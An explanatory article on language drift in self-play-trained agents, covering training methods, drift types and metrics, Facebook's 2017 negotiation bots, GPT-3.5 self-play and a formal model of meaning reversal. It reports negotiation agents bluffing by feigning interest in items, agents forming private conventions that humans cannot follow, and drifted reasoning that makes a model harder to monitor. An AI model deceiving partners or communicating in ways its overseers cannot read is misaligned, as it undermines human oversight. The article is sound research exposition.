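# Language drift when agents that start with English are fine-tuned by self-play

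## How English-speaking agents are trained on shared tasks, and the kinds of drift that follow

In language drift, an artificial agent's messages move away from human language while the agent trains for some other goal. The agents are neural networks that first learn to produce English by imitating human-written text. Researchers then train them further to succeed at a task, such as dividing a pile of objects with a partner, pointing out one picture among several, or translating a sentence. Task scores usually rise in this second phase, but the English often decays. Articles and verbs drop out, words take on new meanings, or the sentences stay fluent but carry information that only the partner agent picks up.

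Researchers have reported language drift in small dialogue agents since 2017 and, more recently, in the written reasoning of large language models. Drift matters because people have to work with these agents and sometimes check on them by reading what they write. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) note in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that drifted agents do poorly with human partners. Sullivan and Koller (2026) worry in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that drifted reasoning text makes a model's intentions harder to monitor.

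### Two stages of training

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) summarises the usual recipe, which has two stages. In the first, the agent reads the beginning of a human sentence and some context, such as a picture or the dialogue so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word the human actually wrote by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. The text need not concern the later task, since this stage is meant to give the agent a reasonable starting point. In the second stage, the agent interacts with a partner, and training raises a task score.

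The first stage, imitation, already yields fluent English, but the second is needed because imitation doesn't train agents to succeed at the task. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, point out that chat models trained only to imitate fall back on replies like "I don't know", which are common in the training text and fit almost any conversation. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, found that negotiators trained by imitation were fluent but far too willing to compromise.

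*End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that asks yes-no questions to find a hidden object in a photograph. In one game, the imitation-only network asked whether the object was a person, then asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row and got "no" every time. The second stage, training for task success, raised accuracy on new pictures from 45.0% to 62.0% of the human level. A more careful search for the imitation model's most likely questions had already reached 53.0%, but the remaining nine points are a real improvement, and results like this explain why the second stage became standard.

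Ideally, agents would train with human partners. According to Lu and colleagues, this is rare because training takes too many games and the results are hard to reproduce. Instead, a second network acts as the partner. This is called self-play when the second network is a copy of the agent or trains alongside it.

The first stage, training on English, gets the agent to the point where it starts earning rewards. Strub and colleagues used a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words, and an agent choosing among them at random would almost never produce a useful question. This doesn't mean that the agent still needs English once it is earning rewards.

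### The sender-receiver game

Most of the experiments fit a scheme that Lu and colleagues describe. The sender sees an observation *o* and produces a message *m*, usually a string of words. The receiver gets the message and takes an action *a*. Both agents then get the same reward, R(*o*, *a*).

In a picture game, the observation is a target image, the message is a description of it, and the action is a choice among several images. The reward is 1 for the right choice and, depending on the design, 0 or −1 for a wrong one. In a translation game, the observation is a French sentence, the message is its English translation, and the action is a German sentence. The reward measures the quality of the German. Some authors call the two roles speaker and listener, or instructor and executor. Dialogue adds more turns. Negotiation fits this scheme only loosely, because the agents' interests partly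 conflict and each gets its own reward.

### Training a sender through words

The receiver is easy to train. Its error is a smooth function of its weights, so the standard method, backpropagation, can work out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The sender is harder to train because its weights affect the error only through the words it sends. It computes probabilities for the next word and then draws one, and a small change in the weights either leaves that word the same or swaps it for a different one. Because the word can't change gradually, backpropagation can't work out how the sender's weights affect the error. Researchers get around this in two main ways.

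The older way is a policy gradient method, most often REINFORCE. The sender observes *o* and produces a message *m*, and the agents receive a reward *r* when the game ends. If *r* is higher than *b*, a running estimate of the expected reward, training makes that message more probable in that situation; if *r* is lower, training makes it less probable. The update is proportional to (*r* − *b*) times the gradient of log p(*m* | *o*). Averaged over many games, these updates point in the right direction, but the update from a single game is very noisy, partly because there are so many possible messages. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used a vocabulary of 10,000 words and messages of up to 14 words, which allows about 10^56 strings. Another reason is that the whole message gets a single reward, so a word that made no difference gets the same credit as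 the word that decided the outcome.

The alternative is the Gumbel straight-through estimator. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each word's log-probability and picks the word with the highest total, which is equivalent to sampling from the sender's distribution. The receiver sees only that word. In the backward pass, however, the estimator computes the gradient as if the sender had sent a soft blend of all the words, weighted by softmax((log p + noise)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how soft the blend is. The blend is differentiable, so the receiver's error can correct the sender word by word, but the gradient is biased because it belongs to a message the sender never sent.

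Havrylov and Titov compared the two methods on a picture game. REINFORCE usually took about five times as many updates to converge, and it did better only when messages were one word long. They also found that after 400 updates, the other method's biased gradient estimate formed an acute angle with the true gradient more than 99% of the time, which is good enough for learning.

The choice between REINFORCE and the Gumbel estimator seems to matter little for language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained their sender with REINFORCE, and Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel estimator on the same translation game. The English deteriorated in both, so the cause must be the reward, which both methods share.

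### Why the reward does not protect English

The message does not appear in R(*o*, *a*). *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact, using a game with two observations and two messages. For example, the observations could be a cup and a key. The sender sees one of the two objects, each half the time, and sends one word. The receiver then picks an object, and both agents get 1 point if it is the one the sender saw.

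| Sender's word for the cup / for the key | Receiver's choice on "cup" / on "key" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" / "key" | cup / key | 1 |
| "key" / "cup" | key / cup | 1 |
| "key" / "cup" | cup / key | 0 |
| "cup" / "cup" | cup / key | ½ |

The first row is English. The second row is English with the two words swapped, and it gives the same reward. In general, if the sender applies a one-to-one relabelling to the messages of any working code, and the receiver undoes it before acting, every observation still leads to the same action and the same reward. Two objects and two words allow two perfect codes, while ten objects and ten words allow 3,628,800, only one of which is English.

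The argument shows that English and its relabellings earn the same reward, but not that agents who begin with English will leave it. The third row of the table suggests that they might stay, because an agent that switches alone loses all the reward. Two agents with perfect English would therefore have no reason to switch. But pretrained agents have patchy English, especially for words that were rare in the first-stage text, and while the two agents disagree about a word, either one can change to match the other. Jacob and colleagues prove that a pair can end up with the exchanged code even when the receiver starts out leaning towards English.

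Exchanging words is only one of the changes that don't lower the reward. A sender can also repeat a word, or drop one that the receiver never uses. In the guessing game of Strub and colleagues, questions shrank from an average of 7.1 tokens (words or punctuation marks) to 4.0 after reward training, although no rule rewarded brevity. Questions after training included "Is a glove?" and "Is it girl in white?". The partner networks were frozen, so the sender could not agree on a new meaning for "glove" with them. It could still drop grammar, because training with a frozen partner preserves only the distinctions that the partner responds to, and these partners answered just as well without grammar.

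The same argument applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model when its final answer is checked and found correct. The reasoning text plays the role of the agents' message, and Sullivan and Koller observe that the reward does not constrain its wording.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

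The most widely used classification of drift comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), which trained agents to describe pictures to each other. For example, a sender might have to direct its partner to a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a sofa.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, the sender produces "dog dog sofa brown brown", and the receiver still picks the right photograph. Lee and colleagues call this syntactic drift. Lu and colleagues illustrate it with "is it a cat?" turning into "is cat?".

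Semantic drift occurs when agents use a word to mean something other than what it means to people. For example, the sender might describe a sleeping dog with the grammatical sentence "a horse is asleep on the sofa" because the two agents have come to use "horse" for dogs.

Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the partner agent infers from a message and what a human would infer. For example, both photographs might show a dog asleep on a sofa, with a lamp in the corner of only the target. The sender produces "a dog is asleep on a sofa". The sentence is fluent and true of both pictures, so a human can only guess. The receiver chooses correctly because in training the sender always used this sentence when the target had the lamp.

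A single message can show more than one kind of drift. Once the grammar has broken down, it may be hard to tell whether a word's meaning has changed too, because there is no sentence structure left to show how the word was meant to be used.

Lu and colleagues list a different third category, functional drift, in which the speaker's words no longer match its later actions. Their example is an agent that agrees to a deal and then performs another trade. They credit this example to Li and colleagues, apparently by mistake, since those agents converse but don't trade. A closer match is the negotiators of Lewis and colleagues, which sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Functional drift differs from pragmatic drift, which concerns what the hearer infers rather than what the speaker later does.

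### Invented languages and historical change

Agents can only drift from a human language if they start with one. In a related line of research, which includes the main experiments of Havrylov and Titov, agents begin with random weights and arbitrary symbols and have to invent a code. Because the symbols have no meaning before training, they have no original meaning to drift from. Brandizzi's (2023) review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, separates "machine-centered" work on invented symbols from "human-centered" work on agents that use a natural language, and treats drift as a problem of the second. The two lines share their games and training methods, and invented codes help show what kind of communication the reward produces without the influence of English.

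Linguists first used the word "drift" to describe change in human languages. Brandizzi cites Edward Sapir, who in the early twentieth century described a "cumulative shifting in some special direction" in the history of languages. Human and agent drift are alike in that speakers adapt to one another. But Jacob and colleagues, drawing on work in linguistics, stress that the meanings of human words change slowly compared with the tasks people use them for. Large populations and frequent use both help words survive. Two agents trained on one task lack a large population and use words in few ways, and they can completely change a word's meaning within a single training run.

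### Measuring drift

Experimenters track a task score, which measures how well the pair does its job, and a language score, which measures how close the messages stay to human language. The language score can be exact in toy games. Lu and colleagues fix a correct word for every property of every object and count how often the sender uses it. If the task score then exceeds the language score, the pair is communicating some objects with the wrong words, which is drift by definition. Natural language has no such list of correct words, so researchers use substitute measures, each of which misses some drift.

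BLEU, a standard score from machine translation, compares a message with a reference that a human wrote. It combines the shares of the message's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalises messages that are too short. References exist for translations and captions but seldom for free dialogue. BLEU also penalises harmless rewording. Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as an acceptable way to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion", yet the two share only the words "elephants and". Conversely, one wrong noun in a long and otherwise perfect sentence lowers the score only slightly. The messages in their game grew so long that length alone would have lowered BLEU, so the researchers capped the length at that of the French source.

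Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a message is according to a separate language model trained on human text. Low values indicate ordinary-looking English. Perplexity is the same quantity averaged per word and exponentiated. NLL detects structural drift but not changes in meaning, so "democracy is a political system" scores very well even as a message about two elephants and a lion. The score also depends on the kind of text used to train the language model. When Lee and colleagues made likelihood part of the reward, their agents began to scatter quotation marks, which are common in such text and rare in picture captions. Unusual wording is also not necessarily bad. Lewis and colleagues saw perplexity on human messages rise after reward training and cautioned that the agents might be making different strategic choices about what to say.

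Lu and colleagues use image retrieval to test whether messages keep their English meaning. A pretrained network is given the message and has to find the matching picture among 20, so guessing succeeds 5% of the time. A sender that calls dogs horses should fail. The test covers only meaning that a picture can show and that helps distinguish the target from the other 19 pictures. A list of correct nouns may pass without any grammar. Lazaridou and colleagues use a related measure, the probability that a captioning model assigns to the message given the target image.

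Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions instead of single messages. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of log P(*m*) − log Q(*m*) over messages *m* drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For example, an agent might collapse into repeating one common English sentence. If P is the agent and Q is human language, the divergence is modest, because people do say that sentence. With the two swapped, it is enormous, because the agent gives almost no probability to anything else people say. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence in this second direction, averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute the true distribution of human language, so practical work usually substitutes a pretrained model.

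KL divergence can miss a change of meaning. Havrylov and Titov warn that an agent held close to a general language model may still use "red" for something that is not red. Similarly, if the language model assigns "cup" and "key" equal probability, an agent can swap the two words without changing the divergence. Comparing the agent's output with what the pretrained model would have produced for the same cup does detect the swap, because that comparison takes the observation into account.

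The remaining measure is to have a person play the receiver and count successes. It is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these measures that directly tests whether people can use the messages. A low score can occur without drift, because accurate English can be vague. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, people who received a true, human-written caption chosen at random still picked the wrong image in about a fifth of the harder pairs. The gap between the trained receiver's success and the human's on the same messages is more informative, and they use it as a proxy for pragmatic drift. Garbled grammar and shifted word meanings also widen that gap, so it indicates pragmatic drift only where the messages pass the tests for fluency and literal meaning.

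## Negotiation agents trained against copies of themselves

The best-known case of language drift comes from negotiation agents that Lewis and colleagues built at Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2017. Newspapers later reported that Facebook had shut the agents down for inventing a secret language. The researchers' paper covers the drift in one sentence because they had already changed the training to prevent it.

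### The game and the human dialogues

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. In one game, a player valued the only book at 6 points, the only hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. The other valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The players write messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. If the two records conflict, both players score zero, so they gain from understanding each other even though they compete for items. They also score zero if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

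Lewis and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, 80.1% ended in agreement, and players averaged 6.0 points. A small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, learned to imitate these dialogues, which were its only source of English.

### How the researchers kept the English

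In the second stage, the researchers used REINFORCE to train the network to negotiate over 4,086 simulated conversations, with its own points as the reward. They updated only one of the two agents and kept its partner as a frozen copy of the imitation-trained network, because they had found that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". As a further precaution, they made one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates, an early form of what later researchers called supervised self-play.

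Lewis and colleagues report no run with only one of the precautions, so it is unclear which one mattered, or whether the imitation updates alone would have preserved the agents' English. They report that English broke down when both agents learned, but they give no transcript or measurement to show how far.

With both precautions, reward training changed the language little. The network's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The network also ranked 2,083 human messages by how likely each was at a given point in a dialogue, and the average rank of the message the person had really sent improved slightly, from 522 to 518. Few of the people who later negotiated with the agents seemed to notice they were talking to a machine.

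The scores below also cover "rollouts", a planning method that does not change the network's weights. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sends the message with the best average result. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Agent | Points against the imitation agent (agent / partner) | Points against people (agent / person) | Games with people that ended in a deal |
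|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training raised scores by 1.7 points against the frozen partner but lowered them by 0.4 against people. In games with people, only the agent with rollouts and no reward training beat the imitation agent in average points over all games, although Lewis and colleagues conclude that the agents trained or steered towards reward did so too. The reward-trained agents got more out of the deals they closed, but people walked away more often. According to the researchers, these agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation agent because it gave in easily, while people often preferred zero points to giving in.

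This looks like a drawback of freezing the partner. Freezing stops the partner from joining in a private code, but it also stops it from learning to resist a stubborn opponent, so the learning agent practises against one that gives in easily. The paper gives no scores for the pair that drifted, so readers can't tell how much the precautions lowered the score by comparison.

The agents also learned to bluff. Some feigned interest in items worthless to them and later "conceded" those items. This deception isn't language drift, because it works only if the words keep their ordinary meanings.

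### The secret-language story

Facebook disclosed the drift in a June 2017 blog post, explaining that the researchers froze the second agent because two learning agents "developed their own language for negotiating". A month later, *Fast Co. Design* published a fragment of a drifted conversation, which the fact-checking website Snopes reproduces. An agent called Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else", and an agent called Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me to me", followed by several more repetitions. Other outlets then turned this into a story about frightened engineers shutting the agents down.

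Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so when agents in some experiments misused English, the researchers stopped those runs and corrected the problem with known techniques. Lewis's co-author Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" in a post quoted by Business Standard, and added that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise a reward. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), published in *Fortune*, confirms that the team only adjusted the training and continued the research.

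The agents did drift, and Batra explained at the time that nothing in the reward favoured English. It is less clear whether Bob and Alice had a working code. Batra suggested that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn translates a version of Bob's line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", but this is a guess. Repetition can also be a malfunction, like the four identical questions about a ball in the guessing game of Strub and colleagues. To show that the repeated words stood for numbers, someone would have to change how often Bob repeats them and see whether Alice's record of the deal changes too.

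Kahn wrote his article during a similar scare in 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. He argues that the 2017 agents drifted because training kept changing their weights, whereas the Moltbook agents ran on language models whose weights no longer changed. Such models can write about secret languages in fluent English, without any drift, because their training text is full of science fiction and people asking to talk in private.

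### Drift in visual question games

Experiments with picture games from the same year fill part of the gap in the negotiation paper, because one of them varied which agents learned. Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, used the guessing game of Strub and colleagues. The game has three networks, a questioner, an answerer and a guesser that reads the dialogue and picks the hidden object. Strub and colleagues had trained only the questioner, but Zhu and colleagues let the other two networks learn as well and had people rank the questions from five versions.

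| Networks that learned from the game | Correct guesses | Average rank of the questions (1 is best, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 58.2% | 1.71 |
| Questioner and answerer | 65.1% | 1.97 |
| Questioner and guesser | 63.1% | 2.71 |
| All three | 82.9% | 4.98 |
| All three, with pruning | 81.3% | 3.53 |

Imitation alone gave 41.7% correct guesses, compared with 84.4% for people. When all three networks learned together, their success rate came close to that of people, but people almost always ranked the networks' questions last. The questions repeated words and phrases, and the answerer answered "n/a" where "yes" or "no" would have been right.

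The table partly supports the remark of Lewis and colleagues that drift sets in when both sides learn. Letting the answerer learn alongside the questioner hardly hurt the questions, but letting the guesser learn did more damage. The guesser decides whether the other networks earn a reward, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it adapted to the gradually changing questions and kept rewarding them.

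To counter drift, Zhu and colleagues pruned the dialogue before passing it to the guesser, deleting near-copies of earlier questions and questions with repeated words, such as "is it in front left front left front left?". If a dialogue was mostly gibberish, the guesser had little left to read and the agents earned no reward. Pruning lowered the success rate by 1.6 percentage points and improved the questions, though they still ranked well below those from versions in which fewer networks were learning. Such a filter catches only the faults its designers have thought of, and Zhu and colleagues still call drift the major problem of their method.

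Language does not always drift when both agents learn. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) trained a questioner and an answerer to discuss a picture that only the answerer could see. After each of ten rounds, the questioner estimated the picture's visual features, and both agents earned a reward if the estimate had improved. To test the language, the researchers gave people a finished dialogue and asked them to guess which of 16 pictures it was about. On average, people ranked the right picture 2.73 with dialogues from the reward-trained agents, compared with 3.70 for imitation-trained ones. Das and colleagues conclude that their agents "do not deviate off English".

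One possible reason is that they phased the reward in slowly. At first the agents imitated people for nine of the ten rounds and learned from the reward only in the last. With each later pass through the data, one more round switched from imitation to reward. But the game and the reward also differed from those of Zhu and colleagues, and neither team tested the effect of the schedule alone.

Even when agents keep to English, training that helps them work with each other may do little for people. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) replaced the questioner of Das and colleagues with human players. People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the imitation-trained answerer and 7.19 with the reward-trained one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players rated the two answerers as about equally fluent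 and accurate, which suggests that drift was not why the reward-trained answerer failed to help them. It also brought little or no benefit to artificial questioners. The reward-trained questioner needed 4.7 guesses with either answerer. Most of the agents' improvement seems to have come from the questioner, which the human players had replaced.

In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent agents from developing private codes by giving each agent several partners. They reasoned that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to many others, even if a private language would be more efficient. Human judges found the resulting dialogues more relevant and coherent, and task performance did not decline.

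### The same negotiation with a large language model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the item-division game with GPT-3.5, then the most capable OpenAI model the public could fine-tune. They also varied how much the players' interests conflicted by changing λ in each player's reward, X + λY, where X is the value of the player's own items and Y is the value of the partner's items to the partner. With λ = 0 this is the original game. With λ = 1 both players want the highest combined value, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss.

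In their training method, filtered behaviour cloning, two copies of the model play 500 games, starting with only the written rules and no example dialogues. Each game yields two transcripts, one from each player's side. The researchers compute the average score, keep the transcripts that score above it, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. The new model then plays the next 500 games against itself, for up to ten rounds. Lewis and colleagues took the precautions of keeping one partner frozen and mixing in human dialogues, but this method does neither.

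| Reward | Average score between copies, before and after training | Average score with people, before training and at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Both players' points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The highest possible scores in a single game are 10 and 19. GPT-4, a stronger model, averaged 4.3 and 8.8 against itself without this training. Self-play clearly helped in 1,175 games with human partners, unlike the reward training of 2017.

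The model mostly learned to finish the game and learned little about bargaining. Before training, two copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and they often failed because they invented items or contradicted themselves. After ten rounds of training, they agreed in 96.4% of games under the original reward and 91.0% under the cooperative one. When failed games are excluded, the model's scores with people in the original game did not rise with training.

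Liao and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, grammar or word meaning, so the evidence on whether the English drifted is indirect. Under the original reward, dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. Under the cooperative reward, they became longer, and the vocabulary held steady or grew. A smaller vocabulary can be a sign of drift, but it can also mean that the agents settled on a few good English phrases.

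The researchers also had GPT-4 look for messages and proposals in which a player lied about its values, proposed an impossible division or went back on an agreement. The share it flagged fell from 27% to 6% under the original reward and from 24% to 4% under the cooperative one. This suggests that words kept their usual meanings, since GPT-4 read the messages as ordinary English. The best evidence is that human players' rate of agreement with the model rose from 13.3% to 76.5% under the original reward, so its messages became more usable to outsiders.

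The copies still agreed with each other more often than with people. Liao and colleagues attribute this partly to human error, including players who didn't read overly long messages to the end. The result of one of their side experiments may be a sign of co-adaptation, in which agents adjust to each other in ways that make them do worse with outsiders. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on negotiations written by GPT-4, then started self-play with the original reward. Between the second and third rounds, the score between copies fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, while the score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. But this drop occurred in a single run, and a similar run that started from the human dialogues of 2017 showed only a slight decline.

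### A private convention under strict competition

Under strict competition, the copies did develop a convention that outsiders couldn't follow. In this version of the game, each player ends by submitting a hidden proposal that lists the items it will receive, and the players have an agreement if their proposals add up to the pool. The trained model began to list the items its *opponent* should receive instead.

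Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and the players agree that the first gets the books and the second gets the hats. The first should submit "three books" and the second "two hats". If both players invert their proposals, the first submits "two hats" and the second "three books". The total is still correct, so the game accepts the agreement, although each player gets the other's share. If only the first player inverts, both submit "two hats", the total is wrong and the negotiation fails. Players who both invert are using the same exchanged code as in the cup-and-key game, with "what I get" and "what you get" in place of the two words.

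The copies agreed with each other increasingly often, but they didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests with people about 95% of games ended without agreement. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of successful games, which led them to keep even transcripts that scored zero, as long as the proposals matched. If some of those matches came from two inverted proposals, fine-tuning taught the model to invert, and the next round contained more inverted proposals. The inversion affected a formal move at the end of the game, and the researchers don't report any change in the English messages before it. Still, it shows that a pretrained language model can pick up a private convention from self-play within ten rounds.

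### Why GPT-3.5 mostly kept its English

Liao and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference from 2017 but test none of them. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself. Better language models may be more robust. And because GPT-3.5 learned from text by many people, playing against itself may resemble playing against a varied population, which is close to the remedy Agarwal and colleagues built.

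The first explanation looks weak given the number of games. Ten rounds of 500 games make 5,000, and Lewis told Snopes that the 2017 agents drifted after "thousands of conversations". But a much larger model may need more games to drift as far.

The other two explanations are consistent with how much the starting point had changed. The 2017 network knew English only from a few thousand short negotiations over books, hats and balls, while GPT-3.5 had learned from a vast range of text and could follow written instructions. Each of its games also began with a page of rules in English, which may have pulled it back towards ordinary usage.

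But the training method changed at the same time. REINFORCE lowers the probability of unsuccessful messages, and that probability may shift to strings that no person would write. Filtered behaviour cloning only imitates successful transcripts, which at the start consist of ordinary English. So the comparison between 2017 and 2024 can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. Running both methods on both kinds of model, with the same reward and no human data, would separate them. The inverted proposals already show that pretraining isn't enough by itself, because the model and the basic method were the same in all three versions of the game.

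Newer work has extended self-play between language models beyond negotiation. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from 2026, describes a competitive game in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, plays against itself without any additional data. It reports gains on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics and programming. These scores can rise even if the model's wording drifts from human language, so they don't take the question of drift further than Liao and colleagues did.

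## A two-word signalling game and a strategy game: when joint training reverses a meaning

The negotiation and picture-game experiments show that English often decays when both agents learn, but the networks are too complicated to show how a pair of agents comes to reverse a word's meaning. Jacob and colleagues worked out how this happens in a game small enough to solve exactly. Their analysis suggested giving the receiver several tasks at once as a remedy, and they tested this in a strategy game that the agents play through English instructions. They call the sender an instructor and the receiver an executor.

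### How training on one task can reverse two words

The game has the same structure and rewards as the cup-and-key example. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the executor presses a red or a blue button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

A single number describes each agent. θ_I is the probability that the instructor sends the English instruction for the right button, and θ_E is the probability that the executor presses the button named in the instruction. The pair succeeds when both agents follow English and also when both reverse it, so the success rate is

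θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Jacob and colleagues treat training as a gradient flow, in which both numbers change continuously in whatever direction raises the success rate fastest. With a suitable unit of time, the rates of change are

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

Each agent therefore moves towards the convention its partner follows more than half the time. If the executor usually follows English, the instructor gains by using English too. If the instructor usually sends the wrong instruction, the executor gains by pressing the button that the instruction doesn't name.

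Adding the two equations shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 grows in magnitude as e^t. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks as e^−t. If their starting values sum to more than 1, both values rise to 1, which is English. If the sum is less than 1, both fall to 0, and "push red" comes to mean blue.

Suppose the executor has mostly learned English and presses the named button 70% of the time, but the instructor has a bad habit and sends the right instruction only 20% of the time. The starting values sum to 0.9, so the meanings should reverse. The solution for the executor is

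θ_E(t) = ½ − 0.05e^t + 0.25e^−t,

which crosses ½ when e^(2t) = 5, or t = (ln 5)/2 ≈ 0.80.

| Time | Instructor follows English (θ_I) | Executor follows English (θ_E) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 59% |
| 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 2.35 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The executor starts out mostly right by the standards of English and ends up always wrong. The success rate rises throughout, so someone who watched only that rate would see no problem.

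The instructor's habit wins because it starts 0.3 below ½, while the executor's starts only 0.2 above. If the instructor had started at 0.4, the executor's habit would have won and both agents would have ended up speaking English. If the instructor had started at exactly 0.3, both would have moved towards ½, where they can only guess.

In this model, a reversal requires one agent to start worse than chance. If both lean even slightly towards English, their starting values sum to more than 1 and the English meanings survive. The instructor could plausibly start worse than chance, though. Developers typically pretrain the executor on human data, and an instructor without such training may lean either way. If the instructor's starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an executor that starts at 0.7 ends up reversed 30% of the time, and one that starts at 0.9 does so 10%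 of the time.

### Adding a task with the opposite reward

Jacob and colleagues then add a task in which the correct buttons are swapped, so the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. This task has its own instructor, but both tasks share the same executor, which sees only the message.

θ_I1 is the probability that the original task's instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. θ_I2 is the probability that the swapped task's instructor does the same, although in its task these are the wrong instructions. Perfect English therefore means θ_I1 = 1 and θ_I2 = 0. The rates of change are now

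dθ_I1/dt = ½(θ_E − ½), dθ_I2/dt = −½(θ_E − ½) and dθ_E/dt = ½(θ_I1 − θ_I2).

The last equation shows why the remedy works. If the two instructors start with the same habit, θ_I1 − θ_I2 is zero and training at first moves the executor in neither direction. The instructors' effects on it cancel because the same habit is right for one task and wrong for the other. The executor still affects the instructors, however. If it leans towards English, training makes the original task's instructor send "push red" for triangles more often and the swapped task's instructor send it less often. Once the instructors differ, they reinforce the executor's initial leaning.

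Solving the equations for equal instructors gives

θ_E(t) = ½ + (θ_E(0) − ½) cosh(t/√2).

The function cosh(x), the average of e^x and e^−x, starts at 1 and only grows. An executor that begins above ½ therefore keeps moving towards English, whatever value the two instructors share.

With the executor starting at 0.7 again and both instructors at 0.2, the outcome is now the opposite of the one in the table. By t ≈ 1.62, the swapped task's instructor has reached 0, which is perfect English for its task. The executor has risen to 0.85 and the original task's instructor to 0.40, and both then continue to 1.

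Even with the swapped task, an executor that always reads "push red" as blue can earn full marks on both tasks if both instructors reverse their messages, as the relabelling argument predicts. The swapped task only stops the instructors' shared habit from pushing the executor towards this reversed code. It also preserves whatever meaning the executor starts with, so an executor that begins below ½ will settle on the wrong meaning just as reliably.

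The proof needs the two instructors to start equal. Without that assumption, the same equations show that the executor drifts if

θ_I2(0) − θ_I1(0) > √2(θ_E(0) − ½),

which is about 0.28 for an executor at 0.7. If the original task's instructor starts at 0.2 and the swapped task's instructor at 0.4, English survives. If the latter starts at 0.5, the meanings reverse. The limits at 0 and 1 don't affect this threshold, because the instructors move towards each other until the outcome is settled.

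Equal starts are easy to arrange by copying one network. The tasks also have to conflict, because if they had the same reward, two instructors at 0.2 would pull the executor down together.

A larger difference between this model and real agents is that the model describes each agent with one number, so it can't represent most ways of communicating badly. For example, the instructor can't send "push red" for both shapes. Jacob and colleagues note that their model assumes different messages lead to different behaviour, and they leave larger vocabularies to future work.

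### Testing the remedy in a strategy game

To see whether the remedy works for neural networks with real instructions, the researchers used MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019). A player gathers resources, builds an army of swordmen, spearmen, cavalry, archers and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. Each kind of soldier is strong against some others and weak against the rest. The training data came from pairs of people who played together, one writing instructions such as "attack with dragon" and the other carrying them out. It contains 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, each matched with the actions that followed.

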